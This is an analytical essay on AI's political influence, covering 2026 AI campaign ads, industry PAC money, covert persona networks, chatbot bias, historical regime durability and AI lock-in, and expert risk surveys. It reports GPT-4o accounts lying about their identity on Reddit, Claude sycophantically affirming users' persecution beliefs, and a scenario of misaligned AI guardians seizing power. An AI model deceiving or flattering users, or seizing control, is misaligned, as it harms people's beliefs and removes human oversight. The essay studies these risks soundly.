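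Generating text costs almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI would cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Persuading 6,000 voters would then cost between $288,000 and $450,000 instead of $600,000. That saving is useful, but a campaign's opponents can make it too. The cost per voter would probably also rise as a campaign ran out of people who were easy to reach.

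### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that American campaigns and outside groups spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the midterm elections of November 2026. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

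Some of the advertisements were obvious cartoons. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, plotting to take over the state. Another, a realistic video of El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", came much closer to deception. It carried a notice about its use of AI, but only 27% of the AI advertisements the project had found by 11 October did.

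Strategists told NHPR that the advertisements had little effect. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd to work and that voters respond better to true stories from real people. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall anything else about the ads he had seen. Republican strategists expect the next generation of these ads to be much harder to spot.

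A few campaigns tried something closer to the laboratory experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that exchange text messages with voters and can hold thousands of conversations in a day. One firm's 3 million AI texts led to 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Tadepalli cites another case in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

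Both response rates are below the 2% in the first row of the table. If a campaign texted all 10 million voters in the example and got the higher of the two rates, it would have long conversations with 17,000 to 34,000 of them. Many of those people would probably already be supporters, since few people spend an hour texting a campaign they dislike.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the overall results. If AI advertising had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

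This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. October polls could already have counted voters whom advertisements convinced in September. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a one-point gain from AI.

The advertisements were also more a test of AI's ability to cut production costs than of its ability to persuade. One campaign filmmaker said that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film can cost about $200,000 to generate with AI. Viewers can still ignore AI-generated advertisements as they ignore other advertisements.

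The spending figures probably miss the most deceptive material. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project says that it finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for deepfakes, and that its total is surely too low. The project would have had no reason to count an AI-made scene that carried no disclaimer and looked so real that nobody questioned it.

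Fakes can also do damage without winning votes. Republicans in Texas used a fabricated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, that read out his old tweets and added comments he never made. His own advertisements now end with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." Simon argues in an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media could erode trust in all of them, which worries him more than the manipulation of elections. This resembles the loss of trust in Kasirzadeh's scenario, although Simon offers it as a concern and doesn't measure it.

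### Money from AI companies

AI companies and their investors can also influence elections by spending money. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported on Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that, like much of the industry, wants federal rules on AI instead of state ones. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta launched its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation.

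On the opposite side, two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to help candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

Leading the Future's first two advertisements show how this spending can work without persuading anyone about AI. One supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, whom it called a Trump conservative, and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". The other targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for supporting AI safety rules.

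Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A group that wants looser rules therefore has good reason to campaign on other issues. Legislators may also decide that regulating AI isn't worth facing an expensive campaign against them, and that decision would not show up in voter surveys.

This is better evidence that AI wealth is being used to seek political power than anything in the record of AI-made advertisements. It doesn't yet show how much power the money bought. Field experiments suggest that advertising has little effect in general elections, although it may matter more in primaries like the ones Gober and Bores were contesting, where voters can't choose by party. Rival companies are also funding opposite sides, which makes it harder for the industry to act as a single bloc.

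### Covert networks and false crowds

Unlike campaign advertisers, covert operators pretend to be ordinary people, and AI lets a few of them write as many invented people. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

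Some later operations took a longer-term approach. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like or share posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seem to have cared more about keeping the accounts active for a long time than about going viral. A scale based on sudden spread would rate such an operation low whether or not it influenced anyone.

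Threat reports also leave out the most careful operators. An AI company can see only the operations that use its own models, and it can publish only what it catches. Someone running an open-weight model on private computers would avoid this kind of detection. The reports therefore give a reasonable picture of what careless or unlucky operators achieved, but they cover other operators poorly.

Fake accounts may be able to influence policy without persuading the public. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of them, found by an organisation called the Midas Project, that opposed American export controls and argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, and he is probably right about ordinary readers. But a few hundred officials and legislators decide export policy. If some of them mistook the accounts for public opinion, the campaign could succeed even if almost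 nobody else paid attention. Tadepalli gives no evidence that this happened.

The clearest field evidence that AI can manipulate people comes from a covert experiment on Reddit. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. They also lied about who was writing, with one pretending to be a rape victim and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

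GPT-4o had done less well in an OpenAI test, where contractors rated its written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Linch considers the Reddit experiment unethical but more realistic than approved studies, because a real manipulator would lie too. The setting was still unusually favourable, since everyone who posts on that forum has asked for counterarguments. The experiment is good evidence that AI can manipulate people who are already listening, but it doesn't address Simon's attention problem.

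*AI swarms could hijack democracy*, the University of British Columbia's summary of a 2026 policy paper in *Science*, describes what a much larger operation might look like. One operator would control thousands of AI personas that join online communities, coordinate with one another and run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages. Readers would mistake the apparent agreement among strangers for a real movement. Full-scale swarms "remain theoretical", so the paper is a forecast rather than evidence of what has happened.

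Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the university, expects people to respond by trusting unknown voices less. This would protect them from swarms, but it could also help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots movements to get attention. Influence over public debate could therefore become more concentrated even if the swarms persuaded almost nobody.

### Assistants that people already use

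The companies behind the main chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users, whereas a covert network has to find an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One voter in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It gave a disclaimer that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, then compared the candidates on issues he chose.

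Higher Ground Institute (2026), which has an interest in the subject through its ties to a campaign technology investor, published polling in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, the share shown in the middle row of the table. If chatbots switched 3% of those voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.9 points.

However, the 3% figure comes from chatbots instructed to campaign. An assistant with a bias too slight for users to notice might get only a tenth as many people to switch, which would move the margin by 0.09 points. That is a smaller effect than the campaign chatbot's in the first row, but the same bias could affect every race in the country at once, at no extra cost.

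OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may also select information that supports a voter's existing views, which would strengthen those views without favouring either party.

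Campaigns are also learning to influence what the assistants tell people. People who monitored chatbots during California's primary found that the models relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms, Facebook posts and the election website Ballotpedia. Higher Ground Institute advises campaigns to give such sources accurate, detailed material. A dishonest campaign could give them false material, and voters might trust it more because it came from a seemingly neutral assistant.

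AI can also change what people write to one another. A study led by the Oxford Internet Institute asked models from several companies to improve social media posts about contested subjects. The models often changed the position a post took, even when the researchers told them to preserve its meaning. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* (2026), models from different providers tended to push in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. Competition between companies might therefore do little to offset the bias.

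The researchers then simulated how these small changes could spread through real networks of users on X and Facebook, and found that the changes could gradually move opinion. They observed the rewriting but only simulated the movement of opinion, which depends on how much people are influenced by what they read. As a made-up example, suppose rewriting shifts the average post by 1 point in each round. If people's next opinion is half what they read and half their original view, opinion settles 1 point from where it began. If it is 90% what they read and 10% their original view, opinion settles 9 points away.

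A single instruction that users never see can change which side of a debate an AI model favors, which gives the platform influence over that debate. When researchers recreated a feature on X that explains posts, the company's model, Grok, was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The line doesn't mention abortion and may not have been written with it in mind.

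The most direct evidence about everyday conversations comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, an AI system graded the conversations for the risk that they would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values.

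The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. In some of the worst examples, Claude enthusiastically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seem to have sent word for word.

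A rate of 1 in 1,300 is low, but a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 a day with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so these are risks rather than confirmed harms. The data also cover only one company's product.

The study gives some support to the idea that manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. Users rated the risky conversations more highly than ordinary ones, so a company that trained its model to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, which suggests that some of them noticed and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The rate of risky conversations also rose over time, for reasons the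 researchers couldn't identify.

### Whether the effect is small or hard to detect

AI has had little visible effect on elections. This may be because it changes few minds outside the laboratory, or because it changes many minds slightly, in ways that don't show up in election results.

Statistics limit how large a hidden effect could be. In a close two-way race, an experiment that randomly assigns voters to two groups needs roughly

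n = 4 / d²

people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d in a candidate's share of the vote. In the last row of the reach table, the candidate's share rises by 1.5 points, so d is 0.015 and about 18,000 people per group would be enough. Large campaigns could run that experiment. If chatbots moved votes by this much, campaigns would have a strong reason to find out and then spend far more on them.

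In the first row, the candidate's share rises by 0.06 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 11 million people in each group, which is more than the entire electorate. A small effect could therefore decide an occasional close election without researchers ever being able to detect it.

Linch gives the real-world record more weight than the experiments and guesses that current AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense. That seems about right for advertisements, text messages and the covert networks that companies have caught. These methods have to compete for attention, and several independent kinds of evidence suggest that they usually fail to get it.

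The weak results could also reflect how campaigns have chosen to use AI. Higher Ground Institute cites a survey in which 87% of campaigners and strategists used it daily, largely for work that voters never see. One congressional campaign with a two-person engineering team placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. If those calls won votes, AI would have contributed to the result, but a count of AI-made advertisements would not include the calls.

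There is much less evidence for assistants with a mass audience. Researchers can't easily compare users with everyone else, because people who choose to use a chatbot differ from those who don't, and non-users still read what it helps others write. The companies could run a proper test by randomly giving users slightly different versions of an assistant and surveying them later. Outsiders would need a company's cooperation to do this, so the companies with the most influence also control the best evidence about it.

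Election results are an especially poor measure of slow changes in opinion that affect everyone. If AI assistants moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction on some question, both parties might adjust their policies to follow, leaving the margin between them unchanged. Surveys repeated over many years could detect the shift, but it would be difficult to separate AI's contribution from other changes over the same period, and by then few people might remember having thought differently.

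## What history shows about how long concentrated power lasts

Economists have measured how older media affected opinion by comparing towns that received a radio signal or cable channel with towns that didn't. Reception often depended on factors unrelated to politics, so the towns without it show roughly what would have happened anyway. This research doesn't involve AI, but it covers real votes and violence, and some of it covers dictatorships, where researchers couldn't have run experiments.

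### Radio and cable television

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared parts of Germany with good and poor radio reception between 1929 and 1939. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues report that radio significantly reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933, when political news leaned against the Nazis. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Nazis took over the stations. Within a month, the earlier effect disappeared.

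Radio then helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later incited ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that the effect depended on what listeners already believed. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little. So even a dictatorship with a monopoly on radio couldn't make everyone believe what it wanted. The order of events also matters, because the Nazis gained control of radio only after Hitler had taken office.

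The Rwandan station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Because Rwanda's hills block radio signals, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott could compare villages with and without reception in a 2009 draft of *Propaganda and Conflict*, measuring violence by later prosecutions. The final version, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. The broadcasts also drew militias in neighbouring villages into the killing, and he estimates that this indirect effect on militia violence was larger than the direct one.

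That is a horrifying effect for one radio station, but other causes account for about 90% of the violence. The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't disprove it. All the villages were in a country where militias were already killing people, so the comparison can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Reception is also an imperfect measure of listening, since some people within range had no radio.

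In the United States, a stable democracy, cable companies introduced the conservative channel Fox News in 20% of towns between October 1996 and November 2000. Using voting records from 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan found in *The Fox News effect* (2007) that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had the channel. They estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican.

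The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many people watched. Suppose the channel won Republicans 50 extra votes in a town of 10,000 voters. If it had 1,000 viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, it persuaded 5% of them, but if it had only 200, it persuaded 25%. A later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a narrower baseline estimate of 4% to 8% of the audience.

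These results qualify the field experiments in which campaign contact had no average effect on votes in general elections. People choose to watch a news channel and can return to it every day for years, much as they use an AI assistant. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000 and found that it had grown by 2008, as more people watched and the channel became more conservative. They also found that Fox News would have drawn its largest audience with a much more centrist slant. Its owners may have given up some viewers for influence, and the owner of a popular chatbot could do the same.

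DellaVigna and Kaplan couldn't tell whether viewers would eventually learn to allow for Fox News's slant or remain persuaded. But the channel didn't control elections, since Democrats won the presidency in 2008, when its measured effect was larger than ever.

Propaganda also failed to make the Nazi and Rwandan governments permanent. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi government in 1945, and a rebel army drove out the Rwandan government within months. But in both cases it took military force to remove a government that propaganda had helped sustain. How long a society stays manipulated therefore depends partly on what else can remove its rulers.

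### How autocratic regimes have ended

The most useful record of how long concentrated power lasts is *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which lists the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its leader. For example, when assassins killed President Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same leadership group and the regime continued.

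A country can also replace one autocracy with another. Clerics replaced Iran's Shah in 1979 without a democratic interval, so between 1925 and 2010 the country had four rulers and two regimes but a single unbroken period of autocracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that counting changes of leader makes autocracies look about half as stable as they are, while counting only transitions to democracy makes them look twice as durable.

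About 45% of leadership changes in these countries ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, although democracy has become a more common outcome since the Cold War.

The data also cover 4,587 country-years, each being one country under autocratic rule for one year. If all 280 regimes had ended by 2010, about 6% would have ended in an average year. Many were still in power, so the true figure is lower.

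No group of rulers in the data was safe from losing power, which is an encouraging sign that concentrated power need not be permanent. The data are less encouraging about whether life improves afterward. A world could spend centuries under a series of short-lived, brutal regimes, and the people living through it might hardly notice when the government changed. Still, each change is a chance for something better, which a world locked under one regime would not have.

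In preliminary results, Geddes and colleagues found that countries were less likely to become democratic after the fall of a dictator with wide personal discretion, or after a regime ended by force or violence. A ruler who seized power with AI systems loyal only to him would have such discretion, and his opponents might well have to use force to remove him. Several earlier studies found that dictators who fear punishment after losing office are more likely to start wars. The end of such a regime could therefore do more damage than an ordinary year of its rule.

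Regime length is also a poor guide to how long the worst treatment lasts. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Communist parties stayed in power in both countries, so regime length does not reflect two of the largest improvements of the twentieth century.

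### Seventy years of flat wages

Economic power can stay concentrated for a long time without a dictator. The economic historian Robert Allen studied the period when British workers gained little from industrialisation. He calls it "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described their poverty in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) reports Allen's figures, which show that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Wages therefore fell by about 23% relative to output per worker.

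Much of the difference went to the owners of capital. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) reports that the profit rate doubled in this period and that profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. After mid-century, wages grew in line with productivity and each group's share of income stabilized. In Allen's model, new technology first raised the demand for capital, and owners then reinvested their profits in the machinery and buildings the economy needed.

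Nicholas Crafts (2022) disputes part of this account in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers buy rise in price faster than the things they make. For example, if a weaver's pay keeps up with the price of cloth but the price of bread rises faster, he may get no richer even though his employer gains nothing at his expense. On this view, the pause shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades, but it is weaker evidence that owners took the workers' share.

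Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, dates one period of flat average wages and rising wage inequality to 1770–1840, long enough for someone to be born, work and die without seeing it end. He finds a similar period in Britain and the United States since 1970. Universal suffrage evidently doesn't prevent such periods, though it may have made the second one easier to bear.

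The first pause is a clear case of severe distributional harm that lasted for generations but was still reversible. But the way it ended is only limited reassurance about AI. British wages began to catch up before most working men could vote, and in Allen's model this happened because the growing stock of machinery needed people to run it. If machines can run themselves, as Trammell and Patel fear, adding more of them won't raise wages in the same way. Workers would then have to rely on politics much sooner than British workers did.

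### What AI might remove

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), Caplan asked whether the short lives of totalitarian governments were inherent or accidental. Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union fell in 1991. If something about total control makes it collapse, the next attempt is likely to collapse too. But if the earlier regimes were just unlucky, later ones could learn from their mistakes.

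Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a much stronger claim about technology in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future, and to build AI-run institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Whether this would make a bad government permanent depends on what has ended governments in the past.

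**The death of a leader** is the threat to a regime's survival that AI could most directly remove. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on succession, because a successor may not share the founder's beliefs. An AI system with the founder's aims could keep pursuing them after his death. Digital copies would preserve those aims more reliably than any human tradition. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and a regime keeps five copies, compares them annually and restores any that differ from the majority. If the copies fail independently, the chance that most are corrupt in the same year is about 0.001%.

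Even if a founder's aims are stored perfectly, somebody still has to apply them to events he never imagined. An order to keep his family in power doesn't settle which of two rival grandchildren should rule. Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to handle such questions well, and it might, but nobody has tested this over even one human generation. Autocracies already survive more than half of their leadership changes, so preserving the founder's instructions might do less to prolong a regime than to stop it from softening as the Soviet and Chinese regimes did.

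Hadshar and Davidson expect automation to weaken two causes of a regime's fall, disloyal soldiers and dependence on workers. Strikes by oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979, which they could not have done if machines had pumped the oil. But a regime that replaced millions of soldiers, each of whom might desert, with copies of one AI model would depend on that model never failing, because the copies tend to act alike.

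**Foreign rivals** are much harder to remove. Caplan describes the dilemma this creates for totalitarian states, which have to compete with freer ones. To keep up, the regime has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, where they may lose faith in the system. Isolation protects their faith but lets the country fall behind. Tokugawa Japan was not totalitarian, but it illustrates the problem. Its rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and stayed in power, then fell in 1868, only 15 years after American warships arrived.

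AI advisers that never lose faith could ease this dilemma, but they wouldn't stop a stronger neighbour from invading, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. He worries that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead people to accept a world government, much as Narayanan worries that defences against superintelligence would concentrate power. Finnveden and colleagues' scenario likewise requires most of the world's economic and military power to support the AI-run institution, or at least not oppose it.

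Readers of Caplan's 2005 post disagreed about what a world state would be like. One thought its subjects would have nothing better to compare it with, and cited ancient Egypt, which lasted a very long time with little outside pressure. Another pointed out that a world ruler could not blame a foreign enemy for hardship or use one to justify emergency powers. Both effects seem plausible, but a world state's freedom from invasion probably matters more than its ruler's lack of a foreign enemy to blame.

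Lock-in requires every cause of a regime's end to become extremely rare, including causes nobody has thought of. As a made-up example, suppose a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, with 0.6% from a leader's death, 0.6% from disloyal soldiers, 0.4% from strikes and unrest, and 0.4% from foreign rivals. If AI removed the first three causes completely, the yearly chance would fall to 0.4%. The regime would then have an even chance of lasting about 170 years, which is dreadful but far from permanent.

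This condition is hard to meet. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this one of the weakest parts of his argument and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### The yearly chance of ending

If a regime has a constant chance h of ending each year, the chance that it lasts t years is (1 − h)^t. Its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is

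ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

or roughly 0.69 divided by h when h is small.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11 years | 0.2% | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

The first row uses the ceiling from the post-war data. Two analysts could agree about a future dictatorship's prisons, censorship and share of the world's wealth, yet disagree about whether the harm would be lasting or permanent solely because they estimate different chances of it ending each year. An analyst who puts that chance at 2% would expect many people alive today to outlast the dictatorship, while one who puts it at 0.01% would expect it to last longer than all of written history so far.

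Whether the second analyst should call it an existential catastrophe depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Assume that every year counts equally, that years under the regime are worth nothing, and that people recover fully once it ends. If humanity's future is T years long, the expected share of it that the regime takes up is about

(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

| Yearly chance of ending | Future of 10,000 years | Future of a million years | Future of a billion years |
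|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.000005% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Under the 50% threshold that Greaves considers reasonable, the regime with a 0.01% chance of ending each year would be an existential catastrophe if humanity had 10,000 years ahead of it, but not if it had a million. If the future lasts a billion years, as Bostrom estimates, the annual chance would have to be below about 1.6 in a billion. Even an empire that lasted many times longer than Rome would fall far short of the duration required. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a regime could last millions or trillions of years, and evidence that AI makes dictators more secure does not alone establish that claim.

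Full recovery is an optimistic assumption, however. A regime could start a war that kills everyone, use up resources that its successors need, or give way to another just as bad. In the last case, the relevant number is the yearly chance that the whole series of bad governments ends. Even a short-lived regime can be an existential catastrophe if it destroys something irreplaceable.

Averaging guesses about a regime's yearly chance of ending can greatly understate its chance of lasting. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to a yearly chance of 2% and a 10% probability to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because there is a 10% probability that it is the durable kind, which would very likely last that long. Using the average yearly chance of about 1.8% would instead give roughly one chance in 80 million. Even a modest probability that AI makes lock-in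 possible therefore accounts for nearly all of the danger.

In Econlib (2008), Caplan puts the probability at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, its yearly chance of ending, if constant, could be no higher than about 0.3% for his estimate to hold. This is at most a twentieth of the ceiling from the post-war data, so he must think there is at least some chance that a world government would be far more durable than past regimes. He describes the estimate as guesswork and adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the probability of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The gap between these figures is unsurprising, since so much depends on the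 yearly chance of such a government ending, which nobody has observed.

### Why past rates may not carry over

None of the 280 regimes ruled the whole world. All of them had neighbours, mortal leaders and human soldiers, so the data can't show how long a regime would last without them. The data set is also too small to measure a rate of ending as low as 0.01% a year. At that rate, the expected number of endings in 4,587 country-years is only about 0.5, so researchers could easily have seen none.

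The period after 1946 was also unusual. European empires broke up, two superpowers backed coups and rebellions against each other's allies, and then one superpower collapsed. Some earlier governments lasted much longer, including the Tokugawa, who ruled for about 265 years. Without such upheavals, future autocracies might therefore last longer even if AI contributed nothing.

But AI could also make regimes less durable. If it made technology change ten times as fast, each year might bring as many dangers to a government as a decade does now. A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year would then have about an 18% chance, and a half-life of little more than three years. Its opponents would have AI too, unless it could keep the technology from them. The AI systems protecting the rulers might also be misaligned and seize power themselves. That would end the regime without freeing anyone, and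 the AI systems might be harder to remove than the rulers they replaced.

A regime's chance of ending could also change over its life. A government can't start out permanent, because it first has to replace its soldiers and workers with machines and then defeat or absorb its foreign rivals. Until it has done so, the old causes of collapse still apply. If the process took 20 years and the regime had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of falling before it became permanent. At the 6% ceiling, that chance would be about 71%.

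## Surveys of experts and the severity grades set by laboratories and governments

Nobody has observed how long a regime backed by advanced AI would last, so researchers have asked specialists to guess how likely the worst outcomes are. The answers show which dangers specialists take seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of what will happen, because nobody has a track record of forecasting such events.

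### Worry about manipulation and estimates of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023. Some respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents also estimated the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", answering one of three versions of the question.

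AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| The same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% |
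| The same about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| The same about worse economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability of the same | 16.2% | 18.3% |

In the later survey, only 46% expressed this much concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers therefore seem to worry far more about manipulation than about an AI takeover. But concern depends on severity as well as probability. Two researchers might both call mass manipulation a substantial concern, one because they think it almost certain but fairly mild, the other because they think it unlikely but ruinous. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these views.

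A survey can avoid this problem by asking about likelihood and impact separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause extreme income inequality in the next decade or two, and then how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Neither question covers whether later generations could reverse the harm.

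The extinction question mentions permanence, but it is unclear whether it covers permanent rule by a small group. Suppose a respondent expects ten people with loyal AI to rule the world permanently. Most people would have lost all their power, but the species would arguably still be in charge through those ten. Respondents would differ on whether this counts as disempowerment of the species. The item on authoritarian control doesn't specify how long the control would last. Neither question therefore gives a probability for a permanent human dictatorship.

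### How much the wording matters

In 2023, one group of survey respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Specifying a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

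This makes the apparent rise between the two surveys less impressive. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but a change of wording had produced the same difference within a single year. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

Other questions were even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. In the later survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

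Grace and colleagues also describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably less affected by such differences, because they are used to working with numbers.

Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as the probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected its report after readers objected.

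### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. For the later survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Among those who answered one of the extinction questions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

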